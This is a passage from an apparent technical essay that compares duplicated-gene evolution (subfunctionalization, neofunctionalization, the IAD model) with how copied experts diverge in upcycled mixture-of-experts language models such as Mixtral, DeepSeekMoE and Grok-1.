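Copy B must now keep its eye region and its coding region, because selection acts against animals that lose either. Three parts can still fail harmlessly: A's limb region, A's coding region and B's limb region. Losing either part of A leaves A with no function. But if B's limb region fails, only A can work in the limb and only B can work in the eye, so the animal needs both copies. This happens with probability r/(2r + c), which makes the overall chance of subfunctionalization

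P = 2r/(2r + c) × r/(2r + c) = 2r²/(2r + c)²

When r = c, the possible histories are as follows.

| First loss | Second loss | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding region | – | 3/9 | One copy lost |
| A regulatory region | The same copy's other regulatory region | 2/9 | One copy lost |
| A regulatory region | The same copy's coding region | 2/9 | One copy lost |
| A regulatory region | The other copy's other regulatory region | 2/9 | Both copies preserved |

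The general formula in Force and colleagues' paper, which allows any number of regulatory regions, reduces to this result for two. If s is the regulatory regions' share of all null mutations, 2r/(2r + c), the chance of subfunctionalization is s²/2. A 10% chance therefore requires s = 0.447, close to the 0.448 in the paper's table of critical values. With two regions the chance can't exceed one half, because even if coding regions never failed, the second loss would be as likely to disable copy A completely as to make it indispensable.

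Extra regulatory regions raise the chance of subfunctionalization. If each region fails as often as the coding region, the general formula gives 22% for two regions and 40% for three. Regulatory regions may fail much less often than coding regions, though. For a gene with five regions, Force and colleagues put the chance at about 10% if each fails at a tenth of the coding region's rate, and about 30% if each fails at three tenths of it.

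Subfunctionalization is quick on an evolutionary scale. If mutations disable each regulatory region about once in ten million years, it takes an average of at most 12.5 million years, and about 4 million or less for genes with more than five regions. Some regions usually remain intact in both copies at that point, and later mutations disable each of these in one copy or the other at random.

### Division without improvement

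Neither copy gets better at anything in this sequence. Drift spreads the damage, and selection only prevents the loss of the last working version of each part. *The limits of subfunctionalization* (2007) explains that the model needs only stabilizing selection, which maintains an existing function. The two copies together end up doing what one gene did before, and the organism depends on both because each has lost parts that the other still has.

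The DDC model assumes that beneficial mutations are rare enough to ignore, that all the regulatory regions fail independently at the same rate, and that the population is fairly small. The effective population size (the size of an idealized population in which drift would be equally strong) multiplied by the null mutation rate must be below 0.01. If that rate is one in a million, the effective size must be below 10,000. In much larger populations, individuals with no working copy of either duplicate appear often enough for selection to oppose null mutations, and beneficial mutations also appear more often. Force and colleagues therefore expected subfunctionalization to be more important in small populations and neofunctionalization in large ones.

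The assumption that functions fail independently is often wrong. Regulatory regions for different tissues can overlap or share protein-binding sites, so one mutation may disable two functions at once. Suppose two regions both use the binding sites of a third, and one copy of the gene loses the first region's function while the other copy loses the second's. Neither copy can then lose the shared sites without also losing the function that only it still performs. Both copies will therefore keep the third function indefinitely, although one would be enough.

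Subfunctionalization can also involve how much product each copy makes. If mutations reduce the output of both copies until together they make just enough, the organism needs both, even though they have the same function and work in the same tissues.

Force and colleagues predicted that when a genome doubles repeatedly, fewer gene pairs should survive each doubling, because copies that have already divided a gene's functions have fewer regulatory regions left to divide. The Hox genes, which help lay out an animal's body from head to tail, fit this pattern. After the first duplication of their cluster, 11 of 14 pairs survived (79%). After the second, in the lineage leading to mice, 16 of 25 survived (64%), and after a third, in the lineage leading to zebrafish, 13 of 45 survived (29%). These figures cover only one family of genes, and other conditions may have changed between the duplications.

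When both copies of a gene survive because each has lost a different part of the original function, they can still gain new functions later. Selection acts on such a pair for much longer than on a pair that quickly loses a copy, so beneficial mutations have more time to arise. In *The Probability of Duplicate Gene Preservation by Subfunctionalization*, Lynch and Force accept that some duplicates clearly gain new functions, but they see little evidence that this is the most common reason pairs survive.

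### When one gene has two functions

Evolution tends to build new functions from genes that already do something similar, though poorly, as Tomanek (2024) points out in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*. If changes that improve one function of a gene damage another, selection can't improve both, and the gene has an adaptive conflict. Duplication can resolve the conflict because each copy can improve at a different function. Biologists call this escape from adaptive conflict.

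Baker's yeast, which can feed on the sugar galactose, has a well-studied pair of duplicated genes. *GAL1* codes for galactokinase, an enzyme that starts the breakdown of galactose. Its paralog, *GAL3*, codes for a protein that responds to galactose by switching on the genes for using it. When there is no galactose, a repressor protein keeps those genes off, as *Modeling the evolution of a classic genetic switch* describes. Another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, still has a single gene whose protein does both jobs.

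The two functions need different regulation. A cell needs some of the sensing protein before galactose arrives so that it can respond, but it needs the enzyme only once galactose is present, and then in large amounts. A single gene with both functions can't be regulated ideally for each. In baker's yeast, *GAL3* is expressed at a low level even without galactose and its expression rises moderately when galactose is present, whereas *GAL1* is almost silent without galactose and its expression rises steeply.

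Hittinger and Carroll (2007) tested this history by replacing coding and non-coding parts of the genes and measuring the altered yeast's fitness. They concluded that duplication had probably resolved a conflict in how the original gene was regulated. Devitt (2007), in *A gene divided reveals details of natural selection*, describes the work as showing how splitting one gene's functions between two copies made the yeast more efficient. One difference between the copies, a change in the spacing of the sites where an activating protein binds near *GAL1*, contributed only marginally to the adaptation.

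The DDC model and escape from adaptive conflict can both end with each copy performing part of the ancestral gene's function. They differ in whether the copies perform those parts better than the ancestor could, so knowing which copy works where isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### When the new function comes first

In Ohno's account, a gene is duplicated first, and a copy may later gain a new function. In the innovation-amplification-divergence (IAD) model, the new function comes first. An enzyme has a weak side activity that does not matter to the organism until a mutation or a change in the environment makes it useful. The enzyme performs this activity badly, so cells benefit from making more of the enzyme, and an extra copy of the gene is an easy way to do so.

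Further copies can follow quickly, because the repeated DNA makes more misaligned exchanges likely. According to *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification*, the number of copies rises until the benefit of more enzyme balances the harm of overproducing proteins from neighbouring genes, which the duplication has usually copied too. With more copies, a mutation that improves the side activity is more likely to occur. Once one copy performs that activity well, the cell no longer needs the extra copies, and the array can shrink to two specialist genes.

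This avoids Ohno's dilemma, in which selection does not protect a spare copy before it gains a beneficial mutation. Here the extra copies are useful from the start, so selection can maintain them until such a mutation occurs.

Näsvall and colleagues tested the idea in the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in 2012. The HisA enzyme helps make the amino acid histidine, and the related TrpF enzyme carries out a similar reaction in making tryptophan. The researchers started with a HisA variant that could do both and selected for both functions. Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson (2020) recount in *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions* that evolution proceeded mainly by duplication followed by specialization of the copies, which they took to imply a strong trade-off between the two activities. If the trade-off were weak, a single enzyme could become good at both and there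 would be less reason to keep a second gene.

Duplication isn't the only possible outcome even in this system. *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF* (2026) reports *Salmonella* that compensated for the loss of *trpF* through mutations that gave another gene two functions. Divergence, the final step of the IAD model, can also be slow. *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* finds that adaptive mutations elsewhere in the genome are much more common than mutations that improve the inefficient enzyme. A population may therefore adapt in other ways for a long time before its extra copies diverge.

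### A direct test of Ohno's hypothesis

Extra copies of a gene usually make extra product, so it is difficult to tell whether redundancy itself speeds up evolution. Mihajlovic and colleagues separated the two effects using coGFP, a protein that glows both green and blue. They put two copies of its gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The copies faced in opposite directions, which prevented exchanges that would change their number. For comparison, the group used a plasmid of the same size with one copy already disabled. They could also switch on each copy separately to see whether it still worked.

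Each experiment ran for five rounds. In each round, the researchers introduced about two amino acid changes into each gene, put the mutated genes into fresh bacteria and used a cell sorter to select the brightest cells. They kept the top 60% in the first round, the top 1% in the second and the top 0.01% in each of the last three. They ran 36 experiments, testing six selection schemes with either one or two copies of the gene and repeating each combination three times. The main results come from populations selected for green light.

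The spare copy protected the bacteria from the effects of mutations. In the first round, mutation removed the glow from 73.7% of single-copy variants but only 59% of double-copy ones. If each copy fails independently with a probability of 0.74, both should fail about 55% of the time, which is close to the observed 59%. The double-copy populations also accumulated more mutations at first, averaging 0.83 amino acid changes per gene after one round, compared with 0.46 in the single-copy populations.

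Some useful combinations of mutations also appeared earlier in the double-copy populations. One pair, which together make the protein glow greener and fold better, passed a frequency of 1% in the third round in these populations and in the fourth round in the others.

But the double-copy populations didn't become greener faster. They were brighter throughout, but they had started out about 1.5 times as bright because two working genes make more protein. Relative to their starting brightness, the single-copy populations did better in rounds one, two and five, with no significant difference in rounds three and four. Meanwhile, the share of cells in the double-copy populations with an inactive copy rose from 38% after one round to 81% after four.

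The group expected that selecting for green and blue light together would lead one gene copy to specialize in green and the other in blue, because improving the green glow tends to reduce the blue. They found no such specialization among the cells that still had two working copies.

These results support Ohno's claim that redundancy lets variation build up, and they show how quickly decay can overtake that process. They don't show how often neofunctionalization succeeds in nature. Single amino acid changes were enough to make coGFP much greener, so the bacteria had little need for the combinations of mutations that a spare copy might make easier to reach. The mutation rate was also much higher than in the wild, and selection was much stronger. Finally, the experiment fixed the number of copies at two, which ruled out the further amplification that the IAD model depends on.

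The experiment also does not test the DDC model, because the coGFP genes had no separate regulatory regions to divide and the populations were too large for drift to matter in five rounds.

### Nearly a million duplications

Laboratory experiments can follow only a few genes over short periods. *Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling* (2025) instead analyses 926,814 duplications in the family trees of genes from 143 organisms. Each duplication splits a gene's family tree into two branches, and the length of each branch reflects how much that copy's protein sequence has changed. The analysis estimates each branch's expected length from the usual rate of change in its gene family, then identifies branches that are significantly longer or shorter.

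In 86% of cases the two copies had evolved at similar rates by this measure. In the other 14%, one copy had usually changed at the typical rate for its family and the other unusually fast. We would expect uneven pairs like these under Ohno's account, in which one copy stays close to the ancestor while the other changes.

The symmetrical pairs, which are the large majority, are harder to interpret. Both subfunctionalization through regulatory regions and continued redundancy could leave two equally conserved proteins. Many pairs may also be too young to have diverged, since about 70% of the duplications were on the outermost branches of the trees, where asymmetrical pairs were less common than on deeper branches.

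The lopsided pairs tend to differ in function. The analysis compared the structure of each copy's protein with that of a related gene outside the duplication, using a score that equals 1 for identical structures. The median was 0.766 for the slower-changing copy and 0.723 for the faster one. In symmetrical pairs, the scores were 0.856 and 0.851. The copies in lopsided pairs were also less similar in their activity across tissues. These results support the idea that the slower copy usually keeps the ancestral function.

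Changes in sequence can affect structure scores, so the analysis compared each copy with an outside gene at a similar sequence distance. The distances could differ by up to 20 percentage points, but stricter limits gave similar trends.

Data from mammals suggest that duplicated genes may often take longer to divide their functions than the DDC calculation implies. University of Lausanne notes (2017) on the study *Coregulation of tandem duplicate genes slows evolution of subfunctionalization in mammals* report very few cases of subfunctionalization or neofunctionalization among recent duplicates. As the study's title indicates, copies that lie next to each other on a chromosome tend to share their regulation, which slows this division. Force and colleagues deliberately excluded such neighbouring duplicates from their model, which covers copies of whole chromosomes or genomes. Where division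 is slow, something else has to preserve the second copy in the meantime, perhaps a need for more of the gene's product.

### How biologists tell the fates apart

A few tests can distinguish the classic fates of duplicated genes from each other and from continued redundancy. With changes, some of these tests also apply to copied experts.

| State of the pair | Effect of disabling each copy | Comparison with an unduplicated relative |
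|---|---|---|
| Nonfunctionalization | Only one copy's loss matters | One copy covers the relative's functions, and the other has none |
| Continued redundancy | Neither loss matters alone, but losing both does | Each copy covers all the relative's functions |
| Subfunctionalization | Each loss affects a different part of the old function | The copies cover the relative's functions only together |
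| Neofunctionalization | One loss affects the old function, and the other a new one | One copy has a function that the relative lacks |

Real pairs are often less tidy. In a pair that has undergone quantitative subfunctionalization, for instance, disabling either copy reduces the same function.

Knocking out, or disabling, one copy of a duplicated gene can fail to reveal functions that the other copy covers. In maize, the paralogs *ZAG1* and *ZMM2* help form the reproductive parts of the flower. *ZAG1* is highly active in the developing carpels, the female parts, and *ZMM2* in the stamens, the male parts. Knocking out *ZAG1* affects only early carpel development, apparently because *ZMM2* takes over later. Force and colleagues proposed knocking out both genes and comparing the plants with *Arabidopsis* mutants that lack *AGAMOUS*, the single gene that corresponds to both. If the maize genes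 had simply divided the ancestral function, the double mutant should have the same defects.

Researchers use complementation tests to find out whether one gene can do the job of another. To compare two paralogs, they can take an organism that lacks one of them and put the other's coding region under the control of the missing gene's regulatory regions. If this restores the missing function, the proteins are still interchangeable and the copies differ mainly in where or when cells make them. If it doesn't, the proteins themselves have probably changed. Hittinger and Carroll used a similar approach when they replaced genes in yeast, and they also measured fitness to test whether dividing functions between the copies had brought an advantage.

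Expression breadth is the range of tissues and developmental stages in which a gene is active. After subfunctionalization through regulatory regions, each copy should have a narrower range than the ancestral gene. *Identification and Expression of the Family of Classical Protein-Tyrosine Phosphatases in Zebrafish* examined a family of enzymes in which 14 of the 37 mammalian genes have two counterparts in zebrafish. Half of these pairs had complementary expression patterns, and half had similar ones. The method couldn't detect differences between individual cells, so some of the similar pairs may also have subfunctionalized.

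If one copy of a gene is active only in the fin and the other only in the nervous system, the ancestral gene may have been active in both and each copy lost one site, or one copy may have gained a new site. Comparing them with the gene in a relative without the duplication helps to distinguish these cases. The zebrafish gene *eng1* is active in the bud that becomes the pectoral fin, and its paralog *eng1b* is active in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Mice and chickens have a single corresponding gene, *En1*, which is active in both the forelimb bud and those neurons. Each zebrafish copy therefore probably lost one site, and neither is likely to have gained one.

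The relative's gene has also been evolving, so it only approximates the ancestral gene. Force and colleagues therefore recommended using closely related species and recently preserved duplicates. A pair that first survived by dividing an old function may later gain new ones, which would make it look as if neofunctionalization had preserved it from the start.

Whether two gene copies have taken on different functions can also depend on what a researcher counts as a function. *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* notes that some biologists mean a protein's biochemical activity, while Force and colleagues emphasize where a gene is active. Two copies that make the same protein in different tissues are redundant by the first definition, but by the second they have divided the work. Mutations that damage a gene's old function can also give it a new one. *Evolution of a New Function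 by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* describes this in a duplicated receptor gene from a small marine relative of the vertebrates.

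## How alike the experts are in upcycled and from-scratch models

Biologists usually conclude that two genes with very similar sequences descend from one gene, because unrelated genes are unlikely to arrive at the same long sequence by chance. Similarly, if copying leaves a lasting trace, the weights of upcycled experts should still resemble each other after long training, while those of experts that began with separate random weights should not. However, the similarity of two experts' weights doesn't establish whether they do the same job.

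### How to compare two experts

The usual measure is cosine similarity. Write out all the numbers in one expert's weight matrix as a long list u, do the same for another expert to get v, and compute

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Random lists this long have a similarity very close to 0. One of Mixtral's expert matrices has about 59 million entries, and two random matrices of that size would typically have a similarity about 0.0001 above or below 0, so even 0.1 would be too large to attribute to chance.

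This measure compares the lists entry by entry, so shuffling an expert's hidden units changes the result even though the expert still computes the same function. If two units have weights 3 and −1, for example, swapping them gives a similarity of −0.6 between the original and the swapped version. The fix is to reorder one expert's units to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing them, which takes a lot of computation for layers with thousands of units. Even then, two experts can compute the same function with different weights. In a SwiGLU layer, doubling a unit's column in V and halving its row in W₂ leaves the output unchanged.

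Comparing outputs avoids both problems. Both experts process the same token, and the cosine similarity of their output vectors measures how far they agree. But the result depends on which tokens are used, and these usually include many that the router would never send to one or both experts. An average can also hide a few tokens on which the experts disagree sharply. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it treats two experts as identical even if one's output is always twice the other's.

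All three measures capture diversity rather than specialization, although papers often use the words interchangeably. Some papers measure diversity only before training. *SPRI*, for example, calculates it as one minus the average similarity of the experts' initial output matrices.

### Mixtral and the Mistral layer

In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied all three measures to Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and xAI's Grok-1. They also included Mistral 7B, a dense model from the company that made Mixtral. Mistral 7B is the obvious candidate for Mixtral's parent because its feed-forward layers have the same dimensions as Mixtral's experts.

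| | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 46.7 billion | 16.4 billion | 314 billion |
| Experts per MoE layer | 8 | 64, plus 2 shared | 8 |
| Hidden units per expert | 14,336 | 1,408 | 32,768 |
| Starting weights | Undisclosed | Random | Random |
| Weight similarity between experts | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Weight similarity after reordering | Almost unchanged | About 0.01 | About 0.01 |
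| Agreement in unit order (Kendall's tau) | 0.75 | −0.0002 | −0.0003 |
| Output similarity between experts | Varies by layer, over 0.8 for many pairs in the last two | Mostly near 0 | High |

Mixtral's experts had a weight similarity of about 0.6 with the Mistral layer in the same position, roughly twice their similarity to each other. These similarities tended to be lower in the deeper layers, from about the 22nd to the 30th. In some layers, one expert was unlike all the others and also less like the Mistral layer. This was most often expert 3, which is odd because having the same number doesn't link experts in different blocks.

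The near-zero similarities in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 do not arise just because the experts' hidden units are in different orders. For a selection of layers, Lo and colleagues found the order of one expert's hidden units that best matched another's. Reordering raised the similarity considerably in relative terms, but only to about 0.01. This method can only overstate the match, because it reordered each of an expert's three matrices separately, whereas a real reordering has to move the same units in all three.

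In Mixtral, the best order was close to the existing one. Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of units, is 1 if all pairs keep their order, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Mixtral's average of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs kept their order, so the best match for an expert's 500th unit is usually near the 500th position in another expert.

The same correspondence appears when the model runs. For a given token, hidden units with the same number often had similar activations across Mixtral's experts, and these patterns also resembled those in the Mistral layer. This rarely happened in DeepSeekMoE. A biologist would call the matching units in Mixtral homologous, meaning they derive from the same part of a common ancestor.

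However, from-scratch experts aren't completely unrelated. Lo and colleagues also averaged each matrix over its hidden units and compared the averages, which removes the effect of the units' order. For the matrix inside the Swish function, the averages of DeepSeekMoE's experts sometimes had similarities above 0.4. Averaging is crude, since two experts that each strengthened a different unit by the same amount would look identical. But the result suggests that separately initialized experts can come to share broad tendencies in what activates their units.

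Pairs of experts that were alike by this averaged measure also tended to have similar router weights. The relationship accounted for 33% of the variation in Mixtral and 40% in DeepSeekMoE, averaged over layers. Since the relationship is at least as strong in DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, it is probably a general feature of trained MoEs and not a trace of copying.

### Drifting away from one ancestor

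Why should Mixtral's experts be more like the Mistral layer than like each other? A short calculation, which Lo and colleagues do not make, gives a possible reason. Let a be the ancestor's weights, scaled to length 1. An expert whose similarity to the ancestor is 0.6, also scaled to length 1, has the form

eᵢ = 0.6 a + 0.8 nᵢ

where nᵢ is the direction of its drift, at right angles to a. (The 0.8 comes from 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.) The similarity between two such experts is

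eᵢ · eⱼ = 0.36 + 0.64 (nᵢ · nⱼ)

If the experts drifted independently, the last term is almost zero. That leaves 0.36, which is within the observed range of 0.2 to 0.4.

Independent drift would also explain why the experts that stood out from their siblings were less like the Mistral layer. If experts drift independently, the similarity between any two is the product of their similarities to the ancestor. An expert whose similarity to the ancestor has fallen to 0.4 should therefore have a similarity of only 0.24 to a typical sibling at 0.6.

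The published ranges are too coarse to show whether training pushed Mixtral's experts slightly apart or they drifted independently. Their overall average similarity is nearer 0.3 than the 0.36 expected from independent drift, but that expected value assumes each expert has a similarity of 0.6 to the ancestor. The 0.6 is approximate, and 0.55 would give an expected similarity of 0.30. Pushing the experts apart also couldn't lower the average much, because eight drifts can't all point away from each other. Their average product can't be less than −1/7, so eight experts that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the ancestor must have an average similarity of at least 0.27 to each other.

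The calculation is more useful for ruling out the possibility that the company trained Mistral 7B much further before copying its layers. Suppose it did, and the parent layer had a similarity of 0.8 to the released one. If each expert then kept a similarity of 0.75 to the parent layer, its similarity to the released layer would still be 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75). But the experts' similarity to each other would be about 0.56 (0.75²), far more than Lo and colleagues found. So if Mixtral's experts are copies, they were probably copied from weights close to those of the released Mistral 7B.

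It is a little surprising that independence fits so well. At the first training step, the experts' gradients are shares of the gradient the parent would have had, so new training data should push all the copies partly in the same direction. The fit suggests that this common movement was small compared with the total drift in Mixtral's weights.

The arithmetic for weights doesn't apply to outputs, where the pattern is reversed. Mixtral's experts produced outputs more like each other's than like the Mistral layer's. In the short test text, the experts that stood out from the others were often the closest to the Mistral layer. One possible reason is that all the experts adapted to the same changes in Mixtral's attention and other layers, while the Mistral layer did not. If so, their weights may have drifted more or less independently while their outputs changed together.

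### Did DeepSeekMoE's experts also start as copies?

The comparison between Mixtral and the other two models depends on their histories, and Mixtral's is inferred. Lo and colleagues conjecture from the similarities that it may have been upcycled from Mistral 7B. Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ResMoE*, state as fact that Mixtral's experts began as copies, but give no evidence. They also say this of DeepSeekMoE's experts. If that were true, near-zero similarity could not distinguish from-scratch experts from copied ones.

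*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contradicts this, at least for the small models in its initial tests. All of those models' trainable parameters were initialized randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.006. These models had about 2 billion parameters, whereas the model in the similarity comparison has 16 billion, so this alone does not settle how the larger model was initialized. But Lo and colleagues list the larger model as trained from scratch, and its dimensions make simple copying unlikely. Each expert has only 1,408 hidden units, fewer than the width of a token's vector (2,048), whereas a dense layer is usually several times wider than that vector. Engineers would have had to cut a dense layer into slices and use each slice many times to fill 64 experts, in which case some pairs of experts should still resemble each other.

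The experiments in *ResMoE* also count against its claim. Ai and colleagues shrank trained MoEs by removing 75% of the experts' weights. They compared pruning each expert directly with a method that first computes a central expert, a kind of average of all the experts in a layer, and then prunes only each expert's difference from it. The second method should help more the more the experts have in common.

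Using the central expert helped a great deal in Mixtral but hardly at all in DeepSeekMoE. Mixtral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.87 to 13.03 with direct pruning but only to 5.38 with the central expert. DeepSeekMoE's perplexity rose from 6.51 to 10.46 with direct pruning and to 10.39 with the central expert.

Even a plain average of Mixtral's experts worked well as the centre. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the original model scored 74.1%. Direct pruning reduced the score to 36.1%, while subtracting the plain average before pruning kept it at 67.4%. This is consistent with the high Kendall's tau, since averaging only makes sense if the same-numbered units in different experts correspond.

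The 75% figure leaves out the storage for the central expert, so these comparisons favour the method, particularly in Mixtral, where one extra expert adds an eighth to the layer. But the extra storage can't explain the whole gain, because the method did better on LAMBADA with 10% of the weights kept in the differences than the competing methods did with 30%.

The evidence that DeepSeekMoE's experts lack a common core is less direct. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to DeepSeekMoE's shared experts, which may absorb what the other experts would otherwise have in common. This could well be part of the reason, since Dai and colleagues added shared experts to stop several experts from learning the same general knowledge. But this explanation gives no reason to believe that the experts started as copies, and random starting weights also explain the result.

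### Grok-1 and convergent evolution

Grok-1's experts have unrelated weights, but their outputs were highly similar for every token that Lo and colleagues examined in the short text. The researchers suggest that the experts behave alike because each is large enough to learn broad knowledge.

This resembles convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. The digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin both cut proteins using the same arrangement of three amino acids, although their sequences and overall structures are unrelated. Someone who compared only the sequences would miss this similarity, which could itself be mistaken for evidence of a common ancestor.

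Training probably produced the likeness among Grok-1's experts. If two feed-forward layers have independent random weights, their output matrices are unrelated, and so are their outputs for almost any token. The experts must have become similar later. This is plausible because all the experts in a block add their outputs to the same token vectors and train to reduce the same loss. Convergence is less of a coincidence among experts than among enzymes, because Grok-1's experts learned within a single network, whereas converging species usually face similar problems in separate places.

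The evidence is limited, though. The short text was the opening words of one sentence, and the published comparison shows three of its tokens. Lo and colleagues repeated the test on longer passages of encyclopedia text, mathematics and code for Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, but lacked the computing resources to do so for Grok-1. High cosine similarity could also arise because every expert adds the same large component to every token, while the useful differences lie in smaller components.

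In DeepSeekMoE, by contrast, the experts' outputs were mostly unrelated for the short text, except in the last layer. The group also reports averages near zero for longer text, but these are hard to interpret because it used a different scale, on which unrelated outputs should score 0.5. The two from-scratch models therefore had similar results for weights but different results for outputs. Lo and colleagues conclude that training from scratch has more potential to make experts diverse. This is reasonable for weights, but for outputs the size and number of the experts may matter more than whether they were trained from scratch. Each of Grok-1's experts has more than 20 times as many hidden units as one of DeepSeekMoE's, and Grok-1 has only eight experts per layer.

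### Similarity during training

A fairer comparison would use the same architecture and data and vary only the starting weights. Wei, Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Kunlun came close to this in *Skywork-MoE* (2024). They trained a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters and saved it after 100 billion and 300 billion tokens. They then trained several MoEs with eight experts per layer for 300 billion tokens each, some upcycled from these checkpoints and one with random starting weights.

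The average similarity between the upcycled experts fell during training, while in the from-scratch model it stayed at zero. Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE show the same contrast, but these two models have known histories and identical designs, so model size and the number of experts can't explain the difference here. Wei and colleagues take the constant zero similarity as a sign that varied starting weights encourage diversification. But experts with independent random weights have a similarity of zero before they have learned anything, and it would stay at zero even if they later learned the same function with their units in different orders.

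They also found that the model with the most similar experts performed worst, and suggest monitoring similarity to judge how well upcycling is going. But the runs did not all use the same learning rate, and the upcycled model with the lowest rate did worst. A low learning rate keeps the copied experts similar and may also prevent a model from learning enough, so the similarity itself may not have caused the poor result.

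Mixtral's experts have a similarity of about 0.6 to the Mistral layer. This is close to what He and colleagues measured between upcycled experts and their parent after training at a high learning rate, so Mixtral looks much as one would expect of an upcycled model trained that way. The experts they trained at a low rate barely changed, so similarity is a poor guide to how long ago the copies separated. Biologists can sometimes estimate when two genes split from the number of differences between them, because mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, but an engineer can make experts diverge several times faster or slower by changing the learning rate.

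Fine-tuning, or further training on a relatively small dataset, leaves copies much closer together. In *DeRS*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined MoE-LLaVA-Phi, a model that answers questions about images. It has four experts in every other block, all copied from the dense model Phi-2 and then fine-tuned. In the first and last MoE layers, the experts had a similarity above 0.999 with each other and with the original layer. At 0.999, the part of an expert at right angles to the original is about 4.5% as long as the part along it.

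Huang and colleagues write each expert as the original weights plus a small difference:

Wᵢ = W_base + Δᵢ

They then tested how much of the difference the model needs. One method deletes a random selection of the entries in each Δᵢ and scales up the rest to compensate. They could cut the parameters of an MoE layer by 65% in this way without a loss in performance. By their formula for four experts, that corresponds to deleting 90% of each difference. (The saving is smaller than 90% because the model still has to store one full copy of W_base.)

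In a further experiment, the experts in newly trained models shared one full set of weights, and each added only a sparse or compact difference. Ordinary upcycling of Phi-2 added 2.52 billion parameters, and the resulting model averaged 60.8 on eight tests of image understanding. The sparse version added 1.11 million, about 2,270 times fewer, and averaged 61.1. With two other dense models as parents, the sparse version scored 0.3 points higher than ordinary upcycling for one and 0.3 points lower for the other.

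These experts are close to what biologists would call continued redundancy, at least in their weights. Most of what upcycling added was repetition, and the model performed as well without it. That may be due more to the short training than to copying, though. Mixtral's experts differ much more from one another, and even Ai and colleagues' better method lost some accuracy on that model.

The router also affects how far copies diverge. *Router Upcycling* replaces the usual randomly initialized router with several routers built from the dense parent's attention layers. In a model with eight copies of the feed-forward layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, after 100 billion tokens, the similarity between experts' outputs was about 4% lower than with the usual router in the last two layers and 2% to 3% lower in two of the earliest. The average test score was 45.8, compared with 43.8 for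 the usual router.

The paper describes the lower similarity as greater specialization. The experts started out identical in both models, so the difference must have arisen during training. But a 4% change is small, and the new router could have raised the scores in other ways, such as by matching tokens to experts more consistently. The similarity comparison also includes only upcycled models, so it doesn't show whether the better router brought the copies closer to from-scratch experts.

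### What weights reveal about ancestry and function

The order of the hidden units is the best evidence of ancestry, because nothing in training would push two independent experts toward the same order. Biologists use similar evidence when two species carry the same remnant of viral DNA at the same place in their genomes. The DNA is unlikely to have ended up there twice independently, so a common ancestor is the better explanation. For the same reason, Mixtral's experts and the Mistral layer almost certainly share a starting point, though the company has not confirmed it.

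A lack of similarity among experts is weaker evidence of a model's origin than similarity is. Long training at a high learning rate could erase the similarity. Experts made from different slices of a dense parent's layer might also have unrelated weights from the start. Each expert would then still resemble part of the parent, so comparing the experts with the parent could reveal a shared origin even if comparing them with each other doesn't.

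It is harder to infer what experts do from their weights. Grok-1's experts have unrelated weights but can produce similar outputs. Experts with a similarity above 0.999 may not be interchangeable, because a small change to the weights can matter a great deal for certain inputs. Mixtral's experts share a common core, but their remaining differences also matter. When Ai and colleagues used a standard method to merge the eight experts per layer into two in 24 of Mixtral's 32 layers, perplexity more than doubled, from 3.87 to 8.32.

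Lo and colleagues found that Mixtral's experts were least alike in the deeper layers and more alike again in the last one, which suggested that separate experts are most valuable in the deeper layers. To test this, they trained six 24-layer models from scratch. One had experts in every layer, and each of the others had an ordinary feed-forward layer in one position. The average test score was 39.8 with experts in every layer, 39.4 when the ordinary layer was first, 38.0 when it was 18th, and 38.9 when it was last.

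The scores follow the predicted pattern, but the differences are small and there was only one model for each position. Perplexity supports the pattern only in part. It was slightly worse with the ordinary layer in 18th place, but it barely recovered when that layer was last. The experiment also removed all the experts in a layer before training, so it measures the value of having experts there, not whether a trained model needs each of its experts.

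In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) compared copied and random experts on the same data, although they didn't fully compare upcycling with training from scratch. They added new experts to two trained dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, and trained them further on legal and biomedical tasks. They kept the original feed-forward layer as one of the experts. The new experts started as exact copies of that layer in one version and with random weights in another.

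The random version did better than the copies only on the legal tasks, by 0.9 points with Llama and 1.6 with Qwen. On the biomedical tasks the copies did better, by 0.6 and 0.9 points. Cao and colleagues argue that starting experts off differently doesn't ensure that they specialize in different subjects unless later training guides them to do so. These scores fit that view, because the random version should have done better throughout if unrelated starting weights were enough to produce a better division of labour. However, the random experts also had to make up for starting without the parent's knowledge, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of being different.

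## Whether copied experts divide old functions or gain new ones

Biologists find out what a gene copy does by disabling it or replacing it with the other copy, and engineers can test an expert in the same way. Biologists have to infer what the ancestral gene did from related genes in living species, but whoever upcycled a model normally still has the original dense layer and can test it directly.

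### Filling an expert's slot

In a trained upcycled model, we can measure the average loss ℓ on the tokens that the router sends to one expert, Eᵢ, while changing what occupies that expert's slot. The slot can hold Eᵢ itself, another expert Eⱼ from the same layer, the dense parent's layer F, or nothing. The router, gate weights and other layers stay fixed. Each fate of a duplicated gene corresponds to a different ordering of these losses.

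| Fate | Losses on the expert's own tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
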